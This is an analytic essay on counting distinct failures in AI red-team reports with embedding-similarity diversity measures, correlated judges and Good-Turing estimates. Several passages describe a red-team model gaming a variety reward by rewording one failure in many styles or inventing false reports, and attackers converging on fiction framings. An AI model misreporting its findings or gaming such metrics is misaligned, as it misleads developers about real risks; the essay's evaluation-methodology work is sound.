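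Report length can also affect the count. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words and, separately, to their first 150. With BGE, the average cosine similarity was 0.452 for the short versions and 0.612 for the long ones. It also rose with DeBERTa but stayed nearly flat with mpnet. With some embedding models, a red-team model could therefore lower its count of distinct failures just by writing longer reports.

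### A rare failure in common words

A set can have no background at all and still lose a failure. If one report has a similarity of $t$ to each of $N$ reports on a common failure, and none to the rest, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1+tN}.$$

The weighting can discard a distinct failure that is only slightly similar to a common one, if the common one occurs often enough. In Duong and colleagues' door-lock software, a single crash with a similarity of 0.1 to each of the 1,600 crashes from the common bug would weigh 0.006.

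Nobody could detect such a loss from the total. In the 100-report example without a background, the effective number is 10.106 with the two failures in A's wording, and it would be 10.103 if the model had never reported them. Their reports gain a little weight, but the reports on A lose nearly the same amount. The bridging report was worse because it lowered the total.

This kind of loss is likely in practice because cosine similarity only weakly indicates whether two texts make the same point. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas had a cosine above 0.8. A random pair with the same idea had a higher cosine than a random pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

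A plausible total can also lead people to stop checking the distribution behind it. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers that the original researchers shared with them. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, alongside more than a hundred rarer comparisons. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own collection, the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor contained 11 different comparisons, one of which accounted for 85% of the answers. Their order-1 effective number was 1.86, which could be mistaken for two ideas of similar size. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, only the individual shares can distinguish the two situations.

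### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to change the similarity scores before computing the weights. A developer can ignore similarities below a cutoff, subtract the background similarity, or make similarity fall faster with distance. The table shows the effect of each remedy on the 100 reports with a background similarity of 0.2.

| Remedy | A | B | 8 unusual | 2 in A's wording | Total |
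|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Ignore similarities below 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 8 | 2 | 12.1 |
| Ignore similarities below 0.96 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Subtract 0.2 and rescale | 1.03 | 1.06 | 8 | 0.04 | 10.1 |
| Twice as steep | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 14 times as steep | 1.99 | 1.98 | 8.00 | 0.13 | 12.1 |
| Correct count | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

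A cutoff of 0.92 works almost perfectly in the example, but only because any two reports of the same failure have a similarity of 0.95 and no two reports of different failures exceed 0.90. Raising the cutoff to 0.96 makes every report count as a separate failure. If real reports behave like the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, no cutoff will cleanly separate pairs that share a failure from pairs that don't. Suppose that 20% of unrelated pairs pass a cutoff of 0.8, with an average similarity of 0.85. In a set of 100 reports, one with no true duplicates would then have a weight of only about 0.06.

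PHANTOM shows how the result can depend on the cutoff. Gallivanone and colleagues grouped prompts whose similarity reached a cutoff, kept one from each group and called the rest redundant. They did this for two types of attack: BAP, which uses a single prompt, and IDEATOR, which uses a conversation.

| Redundant prompts | Threshold 80% | Threshold 85% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 12.1% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
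| IDEATOR | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Both together | 11.6% | 9.6% | 8.9% |

Most of BAP's redundant prompts are such close copies that they would count as redundant at any of these thresholds. IDEATOR's redundancy rate is eight times higher at 80% than at 90%, so it depends largely on the threshold.

These rates don't show which threshold is right, but Gallivanone and colleagues also compared thresholds for the harmful goals behind the attacks. They removed goals that were more than 90% similar. A threshold of 85% would have flagged another 376 goals, and one of 80% would have flagged 661. They stopped at 90% because the 80% threshold often grouped goals with different meanings.

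A cutoff that suits one embedding model can also be useless for another. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. People had rated only some of the accepted pairs as very similar, from 29% to 73% depending on the model. Tacheny then fitted a curve for each model to convert its cosines to the human rating scale. With a cutoff of 0.8 on that scale, people had rated 79% to 86% of the accepted pairs as very similar, depending on the model.

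This is a real improvement, and a developer could do the same with pairs of red-team reports, but someone would first have to judge whether the reports in each pair share a cause. Tacheny also found that the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so a curve fitted to general sentences would probably not suit red-team reports.

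**Subtracting the background.** If unrelated reports have an average similarity of $b$, a developer can replace each similarity $z$ with

$$\frac{z-b}{1-b}$$

and set negative results to 0. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this correction, without the last step, to compare the internal states of language models. Unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several of those models.

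In the 100-report example, the correction restores the total to 10.1 because every unrelated pair has a similarity of exactly 0.2, but real backgrounds vary. If the similarities of unrelated pairs were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, subtracting 0.2 and setting negative results to 0 would leave an average of 0.03. The total would then be about 4.0, and the eight unusual failures would count as 2.0. An unusual report in a set of $n$ keeps at least half its weight only if the remaining background averages no more than $1/(n-1)$. Few background estimates would be accurate enough for this, because the limit is 0.01 for 100 reports and 0.001 for a thousand.

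Subtracting too much background similarity is safer for the unusual failures, but it splits the common ones. With a background of 0.7, two reports of the same failure with a cosine of 0.85 have a similarity of 0.5 after the subtraction. Sixty such reports would count as two failures.

A different approach is to correct the embeddings. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that each embedding model adds nearly the same vector to every text. In the five models examined most closely, the vector's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The average cosine similarity between random texts is the square of that length, so it is about 0.72 for the model at the top of the range, even when the texts share no template.

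Ren and colleagues found that removing the component in that one direction clearly improved text classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened it in none, although the gains were less than one percentage point in the models they examined closely. Whitening goes further by rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and it lowered the scores of all five models they tried it on.

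They estimated the shared vector from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Subtracting it removes the background that comes from the embedding model, but not any that comes from a report template. A developer might subtract the average vector of the red-team reports instead, to remove the template's background too, but that average mainly reflects the most common failures. In the 100-report example, subtracting it would lower the similarity between reports on A from 0.95 to 0.78, and the total would reach only 3.4 (with negative similarities set to 0).

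Liu and Shu show that such a correction can reverse a real finding. In an earlier experiment, stories by writers who got an idea from an AI model were more alike than stories by writers who didn't. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding from each story's embedding and scaled the results back to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared *less* alike with all three embedding models. Those stories had been close to the average, so the subtraction left little of each, and rescaling magnified what was left. Reports on the most common failure would also be close to the average, so the correction would affect them in the same way.

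Multiplying $u$ by $k$ makes the conversion $Z_{ij}=e^{-ud_{ij}}$ steeper, raising every similarity to the power $k$. This raises the ceiling for unrelated reports from $1/s$ to $1/s^k$, but it raises the limit for near-duplicates in the same way. In the example, doubling $u$ only raises the total from 2.0 to 3.7. Multiplying it by 14 gives 12.1, which looks excellent only because an overcount and an undercount happen to cancel. A and B count as two failures each, while the two failures in A's wording count as 0.13 together.

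If unrelated reports have a background cosine similarity of 0.7, raising similarities to a power of about 13 would reduce theirs to 0.01. The same power would reduce the similarity between near-duplicates from 0.85 to 0.12, so sixty near-duplicates would count as more than seven failures.

Leinster and Cobbold treat $u$ as a choice of perspective and suggest plotting the diversity against it as well as against the order. In this example the curve rises from 2.0 toward 100 and passes through 12, so the plot would show a developer that the count depends on $u$, but not which value of $u$ is right. They also describe a compromise between a cutoff and a steeper conversion, in which similarity falls in a straight line from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at a chosen distance, avoiding the sudden jump of a cutoff. If distance is 1 minus the similarity and the line reaches 0 at a distance of 0.1, both hidden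 failures count in full, but A and B count as almost two each and the total is 13.9.

Except for the corrections to the embeddings, none of these remedies can reverse the order of two similarities. If a report of a different failure is closer to the A reports than some genuine rewordings of A are, any cutoff, subtraction or change of steepness that separates the different failure also separates those rewordings. The remedies can remove a fairly even background of similarity, but they can recover a rare failure described in common words only if the true duplicates are more similar to each other than that failure is to them.

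### Severity

Even a perfect similarity matrix would not record how much harm each failure could do. A report of leaked passwords and a report of a misspelled greeting each get a weight of 1 if neither resembles any other report.

Weighting failures by severity instead of abundance doesn't help. Suppose a model finds ten unrelated failures, one of them ten times as severe as the others. At order 0, the effective number is 10 regardless of severity, because each unrelated failure contributes 1. At order 2, it is 3.3, compared with 10 if all the failures were equally severe, so the result looks worse because one failure is more serious.

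Multiplying each report's weight by its severity is more sensible, but the discount for similarity can still outweigh severity. A critical failure rated 10 and described in A's wording would contribute 0.18, while a trivial but unusual failure rated 1 would contribute 1.

Near-duplicates can also differ in severity. For the office assistant, leaking an address book is probably worse than deleting a meeting, though both have the same cause. If a developer keeps one report from each group, as in PHANTOM's redundancy count, they should at least record the group's highest severity rating.

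The safest rule is to have someone read every critical report, whatever its weight. That could still be a lot of reading, since the judge in the Dreadnode assessment rated 40% of the findings critical.

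## When does the weighting count duplicates twice or favour false reports?

The weighting counts a failure more than once when a model describes it in several different ways. It favours false reports that resemble nothing else in the set. Both errors raise the total, so they can hide an undercount.

### One failure in six styles

In the 100-report example, the 60 reports on failure A all read alike. Suppose the model had instead written them in six styles of ten reports each, with a similarity of 0.95 within a style and 0.3 across styles. Each report then has a similarity sum of

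$$1+9\times0.95+50\times0.3=24.55,$$

and failure A counts as $60/24.55\approx2.4$ failures. Writing more reports in the same six styles would hardly change this, but adding styles would push the count toward $1/0.3$, or 3.3. The Vendi Score of order 1 is 6.6 for the same 60 reports, which is more than the number of styles.

If the two failures hidden in A's wording borrow just one of the six styles, the total for all 100 reports rises from 10.1 to 11.5. The weighting counts failure A as more than two failures and still counts the two hidden ones as less than 0.1 together, even though the total is closer to the correct count of 12.

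The remedies for background similarity make this overcount worse because they also weaken the links between styles.

| Remedy | Count for failure A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Subtract 0.2 and rescale | 3.8 |
| Twice as steep | 4.4 |
| Ignore similarities below 0.92 | 6.3 |
| Correct count | 1 |

The cutoff of 0.92 worked almost perfectly when all the A reports read alike. Here it removes every link between reports in different styles, so each style counts as a separate failure.

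### Invented failures

Suppose the model adds ten false reports to the original 100, each describing a different invented failure in different words. None resembles any other report, so each has a weight of 1, and the effective number rises from 10.1 to 20.1. The false reports make up 9% of the set but about half of the total weight.

No similarity matrix can fix this, because the eight true but unusual reports have the same similarity sums as the invented ones. Higher orders are less sensitive, but they also give little credit for the eight true failures. The effective number rises from 2.9 to 4.4 at order 1 and from 2.2 to 2.7 at order 2.

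Some false reports gain nothing from the weighting. If a model invents the same failure a hundred times in the same words, the copies together count as one report, and a false report in A's wording weighs about 0.02. False reports can also reduce the weight of true ones. Ten false reports that each have a similarity of 0.5 to an unusual true report would cut its weight from 1 to 0.17. The weighting most favours false reports that a model makes up only once, so the size of the problem depends on whether models repeat their true findings more than their false ones.

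### What happens when a model scans the same code five times

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured how often findings recur. They had three Claude models, in five configurations, search ten small JavaScript programs for vulnerabilities, and repeated every scan five times. Their reference list was 44 findings from Snyk Code, a security scanner made by their employer, Snyk, that gives the same output every time. The table shows totals across configurations, with each configuration's findings counted separately.

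| | Matched the reference | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Different findings | 158 | 161 |
| Appeared in all five runs | 134 (84.8%) | 22 (13.7%) |
| Appeared in only one run | 24 at most | 80 (49.7%) |

To work out how the weighting would affect these findings, we can give repeats of a finding a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0. If each appearance counts as one report, unmatched findings make up about a third of the reports but half of the total weight after the discount. A team that read from highest weight to lowest would start with the findings that appeared once. There are at most 104 of these, and at least 80 of them are unmatched.

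The discount would also change how the models compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have an effective number of 96 on its medium setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have 30 on its own. Sonnet's lead on the reference list is smaller, at 36 findings to 25. Most of its lead in effective number comes from 60 unmatched findings, 37 of which appeared once.

An unmatched finding may still be true, because the reference list contains only what Snyk's own scanner found. In one program, all 25 scans reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query (SQL injection). Snyk Code had not reported it, but Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. In another program, all 25 scans wrongly reported the same type of flaw. The function that appeared to query a database only printed the text and returned an empty list. Recurrence therefore doesn't prove that a finding is true, and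 the weighting would give each of these two findings a total weight of 1.

The comparison also used a stricter matching rule for findings outside the reference set. A model matched a reference finding if it named the same type of vulnerability, wherever it placed the flaw. Two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they agreed on the type, the file and the line. If a model placed one such flaw on line 40 in one run and on line 42 in the next, it would have two findings that each appeared once. Some of the 80 one-off findings may therefore be duplicates, and the true gap in repeatability is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

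Other studies show that true findings can be rare too. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice, and the share of confirmed security failures that appeared in both runs ranged from 35% to 83% across models. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested several models three times each and reports that none gave consistent results across all three attempts.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. In each scan, an AI agent judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code and reported between 125 and 147 of them as bugs. Together, the scans reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in just one. Nearly all the variation came from the agent changing its verdict on a place it had already examined. The ten scans together found four of five target vulnerabilities, while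 a typical scan found one, so a developer who discarded every report that didn't recur could lose real vulnerabilities.

Findings were much more stable when several judgments within one scan supported them. Of these, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of findings that rested on a single judgment. But stable findings can still be wrong, as the false SQL injection shows, so someone has to verify reports before weighting them.

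### Rewarding a model for variety

These errors become more serious if a developer trains the red-team model to raise the effective number. Rewriting the reports on failure A in six styles would add 1.4 to failure A's count, whereas finding a new failure adds at most 1. Inventing a failure also adds up to 1, unless something checks that the attack worked. The model would probably learn to do whichever of these was easiest.

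Developers have good reason to reward variety, because a model rewarded only for success tends to repeat itself. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model against a defending model in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for successful attacks. After 24 updates, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 81% of the harmful requests in the test, up from 4% or less. The average embedding distance between its attacks on the same request had fallen by 37% to 39%.

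A count of near-duplicates would have missed most of this narrowing. Tava defined near-duplicates as attacks on the same request with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and their share rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. Most attacks still counted as different, even though attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. Tava notes that paraphrases of a single template can fall below the 0.95 cutoff, and did not count the templates.

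In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), measures of variety gave conflicting results. By the end of two of the three new runs, between 80% and 92% of the attacks began with the same four words. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had roughly halved, from 0.21 to 0.11. Yet a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value, which was already close to the maximum. A developer who rewarded that measure would have missed the loss of variety.

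Category labels can also mislead. In one of the original runs, the mix of attack styles became more even during training, while attacks of the same style on the same request became more alike. An effective number would not have been much of a warning either. For a large set of attacks on one request, an average distance of 0.21 gives an order-2 value of 1.27, and a distance of 0.11 gives 1.12.

Neither of Tava's experiments rewarded variety, so they show only how different measures respond when an attacker's attacks become less varied. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, compare training methods designed to produce variety. They argue that spreading attacks in embedding space need not produce different attack styles or kinds of harm. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and rewards an attacker for successful attacks in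 the cell it is aiming at. The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled against three target models.

| Method | Variety it pursues | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | Embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | Risk categories and styles | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Pursuing variety in embeddings filled 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than pursuing none, but still left at least a fifth of the cells empty. The comparison favors QDRT, which trained on the same kind of grid that the test used and divided it among four attackers. When Wang and colleagues had a different language model relabel the attack styles, QDRT still had the highest score, which combines coverage with how harmful the responses were.

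A full grid can contain fewer than 154 distinct failures. Wang and colleagues note that an attack style usually transfers easily from one risk category to another, so if a target has one weakness for role-play, an attacker could fill 14 cells with it. Rewarding grid coverage therefore stops a model from gaining by rewording an attack, but the model can still gain by applying the same attack to new risk categories.

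The attacker's instructions can have the same effect without any reward for variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) prompt their attacker with many specific examples of each harmful goal and many ways to disguise the request. They measure variety by the average cosine similarity of the attacks. Different examples will make the attacks look less alike even if the same disguise works on the target every time.

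### Do more clusters mean more kinds of failure?

Some researchers group failures into clusters and count the clusters instead. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates questions with known answers and looks for patterns in what a model gets wrong. Part of its search explores new topics, and part writes close variants of earlier questions. For each failure, a language model describes the error, and the system embeds this description together with the question. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of embeddings, each a candidate "failure mode", and sets the rest aside as noise.

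Across 12 models, the number of clusters correlated with the error rate at 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cluster count is "a meaningful signal of failure diversity rather than an artifact of the discovery process".

But the correlation could still be an artifact. Every model was asked 500 questions, so one with a higher error rate also produced more failures to cluster. The published figures for four of the models allow a rough check.

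| Model | Average error rate | Failures | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 209 | 10 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 293 | 11 | 27 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 325 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 400 | 19 | 21 |

Llama had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek, but also nearly twice as many failures. Dividing the number of failures by 21 predicts all four cluster counts to within three. These figures are therefore not evidence that Llama's failures were more varied than DeepSeek's.

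But more failures do not always produce more clusters. When Huang and colleagues clustered failures from existing benchmarks, DeepSeek and Llama had four clusters each, although Llama's contained about 241 failures and DeepSeek's about 121. One possible explanation is that ProbeLLM's search creates small, dense groups by writing variants of the same question, and a model that fails more often gives it more places to do so. In that case, some clusters would contain paraphrases of each other's failures, like the six styles of failure A.

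The cluster count also depends on which model writes the questions. In a comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29% and five clusters. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had a similar error rate, 32%, but ten clusters. The number of clusters doubled even though the target model, and therefore its underlying weaknesses, stayed the same.

To check the clusters, Huang and colleagues showed five annotators four failures from one cluster and one from another, and the annotators picked out the odd one 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but weaker evidence that each cluster is a distinct failure, because an annotator could recognize the odd one by its subject even if all five failures had the same cause.

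A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from every model and cluster those. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared ProbeLLM with existing benchmarks, but they do not report doing so for the correlation across models. If 200 failures from Llama still formed more clusters than 200 from DeepSeek, Llama's failures would probably be more varied.

Clustering often discards isolated reports, which neighbour-discounted weights count in full. Huang and colleagues give figures for five models, and HDBSCAN set aside between 32% and 51% of those models' failures as noise. A one-off false report would therefore usually add nothing to a cluster count, whereas it adds 1 to an order-0 effective number. But a true failure that appeared only once would usually add nothing either, and clustering would probably leave out all eight unusual failures in the 100-report example.

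## Does the effective number measure independent evidence, or what remains unfound?

An effective number measures how varied the reports are, not how much independent evidence they provide or how much remains unfound. Whether their writers make the same mistakes affects how strongly the reports support one another, and what remains unfound depends on where the model looked. Statisticians have older tools for both questions. One of them uses the same formula as the order-2 index, so the two are easy to confuse.

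### Effective sample size

A pollster who interviews ten members of one household learns less than one who interviews ten strangers, because people who live together often agree. The statistician Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* corrects for this. If $n$ answers have an average correlation of $r$ between pairs, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent answers.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the formula for repeated attempts by one AI model. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $s$. If the attempts are independent, the share of right answers has a variance of $s(1-s)/n$. Correlation adds a term for every pair of attempts, so the variance becomes

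$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)=\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}} .$$

The correlated attempts therefore give an estimate of the success rate exactly as precise as $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones would. Some pairs can be more correlated than others, since only the average correlation matters. If $r$ stays above 0, the effective sample size never exceeds $1/r$, just as background similarity limits the effective number. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a correlation of 0.1, the tenth attempt adds about a quarter of an independent attempt, and the hundredth adds 0.008 of one.

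The order-2 index has the same form. It is $n$ divided by the mean similarity sum, so if different reports have an average similarity of $\bar z$, it equals

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar z},$$

which is Kish's formula with average similarity in place of average correlation. That is why the AI Security Leaderboard can call its order-2 value an effective sample size.

Correlation often occurs only within groups, such as attack prompts written from one template. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the formula to each group separately. If a hundred prompts come from four templates, 25 from each, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 29 independent prompts. More prompts from the same four templates could never raise this number above 40, but prompts from new templates could.

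Kish's formula applies to a plain average of the answers, but Leinster (2014), in *Effective Sample Size*, shows that the best weighted average has an effective sample size equal to the magnitude of the correlation matrix. Here negative weights have a clear meaning, which they lack for reports. In an example from the statistician Morris Eaton, the second of three measurements of one quantity correlates with the first and third, which are uncorrelated with each other. If both correlations are 0.7, the best average gives the measurements weights of 1.5, −2 and 1.5. Subtracting the second measurement cancels much of the error in the other two, making the result as precise as the average of ten independent measurements.

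A similarity matrix contains no errors to cancel, so a magnitude of 10 for three reports would be meaningless. The link might still be useful, but *100 papers on magnitude* (2024) calls it "almost completely uninvestigated".

### When similarity and correlation disagree

Similarity is computed from the content of two reports, while the correlation in Kish's formula measures how much their authors tend to be wrong on the same cases. Estimating that correlation requires many cases with known answers.

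Reports that look nothing alike can share one mistaken assumption. Suppose a red-team model treats its test account as having no administrator rights when it does have them. The model reads the payroll, deletes a backup, changes a password and does seven other things that administrators are allowed to do, then writes ten reports that look nothing alike. Their effective number is 10 at every order, but they count as only one piece of evidence because all of them are false for the same reason.

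Independent reports can also have a low effective number. Suppose ten engineers each set up their own copy of a product, run the same reproducer and see the same failure. If they all fill in the company's standard form, any two of their reports might have a similarity of 0.95, which gives an effective number of 1.05. That is about right as a count of failures, but it doesn't reflect the developer's ten separate confirmations.

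The difference matters because the factors by which confirmations raise the odds can be multiplied together only when their errors are independent. If a check wrongly confirms a failure with probability $\varepsilon$, Kaur gives one reproduced failure a weight of $1/\varepsilon$, the factor by which it raises the odds. With a false-positive rate of 10%, one confirmation raises the odds tenfold and two independent ones raise them a hundredfold. But if a model that makes a mistake once will repeat it in every session, 150 reports still raise the odds only tenfold.

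### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of correlation among language-model judges. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges.

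The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had an effective sample size of

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18 .$$

At that correlation, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. Five of the nine already gave 1.96.

On 319 questions all nine judges gave the same answer, and it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote was also barely better than its best member, and on three further tests it was worse. (The first three tests below concern inference between sentences, while RewardBench asks which of two answers is better.)

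| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Some of the correlation comes from the questions, because judges who reason separately still tend to miss the same hard or ambiguous ones. Kohli drew ten human answers at random for each MNLI question, and their effective number was 5.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the judges' correlation of 0.391, but most of it seems to come from the models. Even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number for the nine judges was only 2.67.

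Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced their correlation, which averaged about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them slightly more correlated.

These models are no longer current and were tested on multiple-choice questions, so 0.391 can't serve as an estimate for a model writing red-team reports. But it does suggest that repeated reports add little independent evidence. If the models writing 150 reports of one failure were as correlated as these judges, the reports would count as 2.5 independent ones. If one model wrote all 150, they would probably count as even fewer.

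Bay and Yearick found that one model's repeated attempts at a given problem were close to independent, like tosses of the same biased coin. Many runs therefore show precisely how often the model gives each answer. They don't show whether the most common answer is right, and if it is wrong, a majority vote over more runs will return it more reliably. The 25 scans that all reported the same nonexistent SQL injection are an example. When a developer pools reports from one model, a count such as "reported in 150 sessions" mostly measures that model's tendency to report the failure.

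### What people find without the model

A shared model can also narrow what a whole group finds. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network with its owner's permission. They paired the testers by experience and gave each tester eight hours with a separate copy of the same network. In each pair, one tester picked at random could use the coding agent Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model.

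The researchers split every submission into single findings, checked each finding against the evidence and merged those that described the same result. The table's counts of accepted findings are calculated from the published averages per tester.

| | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings, all testers | 306 | 112 |
| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Distinct findings in this group only | 58 | 16 |
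| Accepted findings per distinct finding | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Testers with the model produced 2.7 times as many findings, but as a group only 1.7 times as many distinct ones. Some of that gap would occur with any tool, because a larger sample from a limited pool contains more repeats. A fair comparison would draw equal numbers of findings from both groups, which Yu and colleagues don't report doing.

However, their recordings show testers converging, much as Linux bug reporters with similar tools kept finding the same bugs. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the model reached the internal network, 12 of them through the same web application. Two testers without the model got in through a network gateway instead. No tester with the model got in that way, and the only one whose agent tried had explicitly told it to.

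The 16 findings that only the unassisted group made included ten of high severity and one critical. The 20 testers who used the model may have missed some of these by chance, and a second such group might have found a few. Still, they steered one model for 160 hours and missed all 16, and a model writing reports on its own would probably miss more. When Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone, it made 22 findings, including eight that no tester had made, but it never reached the internal network. The study covered one network and one fairly small model, so the proportions could differ widely elsewhere.

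Other studies find a similar pattern when the sources are different models. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison, the best configuration found 160 of the 265 distinct security failures in two runs, and 38 of the 265 came from just one model. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten small models each search four times for 95 known vulnerabilities. Four searches by the best model found 65, while one search by each of the top four models found 68 on average, so mixing models helped slightly. Twelve searches split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, while the best model's four searches cost $128.

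### Estimating what nobody has reported

The effective number contains no information about unfound failures. Suppose 100 reports describe 12 distinct failures. With a perfect similarity matrix, the order-0 value is 12 whether each failure has eight or nine reports or, as in the earlier example, two failures share 90 reports and the other ten have one each. In the even case, a thirteenth failure of similar frequency would almost certainly have turned up already, but in the uneven case the model was still finding new failures at a steady rate.

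The *Good-Turing estimator*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this difference. It depends on singletons, the failures with exactly one report. Suppose a developer sets aside one of the $n$ reports at random. The chance that its failure appears in none of the others is the number of singletons, $f_1$, divided by $n$. The same fraction,

$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

estimates the probability that the *next* report will describe a failure not yet in the set. The 100-report example has ten singletons, so the estimate is 10%.

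This is a probability, and it could belong to one fairly common failure or to a thousand very rare ones. The *Chao1 estimator*, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates the total number of failures. It also uses doubletons, $f_2$, the failures with exactly two reports. If a failure comes up $\lambda$ times on average in a set of this size, its chances of having zero, one or two reports are about $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\tfrac12\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}$. If all the rare failures are equally common, the expected number with no reports is therefore $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. If some are rarer than others, the number is larger, so Chao1 gives a lower bound:

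$$S_{\text{seen}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}\qquad\text{or, when } f_2=0,\qquad S_{\text{seen}}+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2}.$$

The example has no doubletons, so the estimate is $12+\frac{10\times9}{2}=57$ failures in all. The table shows how both estimates change if someone groups the reports differently.

| Grouping | Failures seen | Singletons | Chance the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
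| Correct | 12 | 10 | 10% | 57 |
| Two disguised failures merged into A | 10 | 8 | 8% | 38 |
| One A report mistaken for a new failure | 13 | 11 | 11% | 68 |
| Correct, plus ten invented failures | 22 | 20 | 18% | 212 |
| Every report counted as a failure | 100 | 100 | 100% | 5,050 |

A small error in removing duplicates can cause a large error in the estimated number of unfound failures. Merging the two disguised failures into A lowers the count of observed failures by two, but lowers the estimated total by 19. The neighbour-discounted weights would lead to this mistake, since only eight reports in the example have a weight of 1. The ten invented failures, which resemble the false findings that appeared in just one of several code scans, nearly quadruple the estimate.

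The definition of a failure matters just as much. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to gaps in machine-learning systems, treats defining a "species" as a key step. A developer who groups reports by the broad weakness they exploit will have fewer singletons, and so a lower estimate of what remains unfound, than one who groups them by fix.

### How far to trust the estimates

Even with perfect grouping, the result depends on a handful of reports. If a 101st report repeated one of the ten singletons, leaving nine singletons and one doubleton, Chao1 would fall from 57 to 53. A common variant, which replaces $2f_2$ with $2(f_2+1)$ and $f_1^2$ with $f_1(f_1-1)$, also gives 57 for the original set but would fall to 30.

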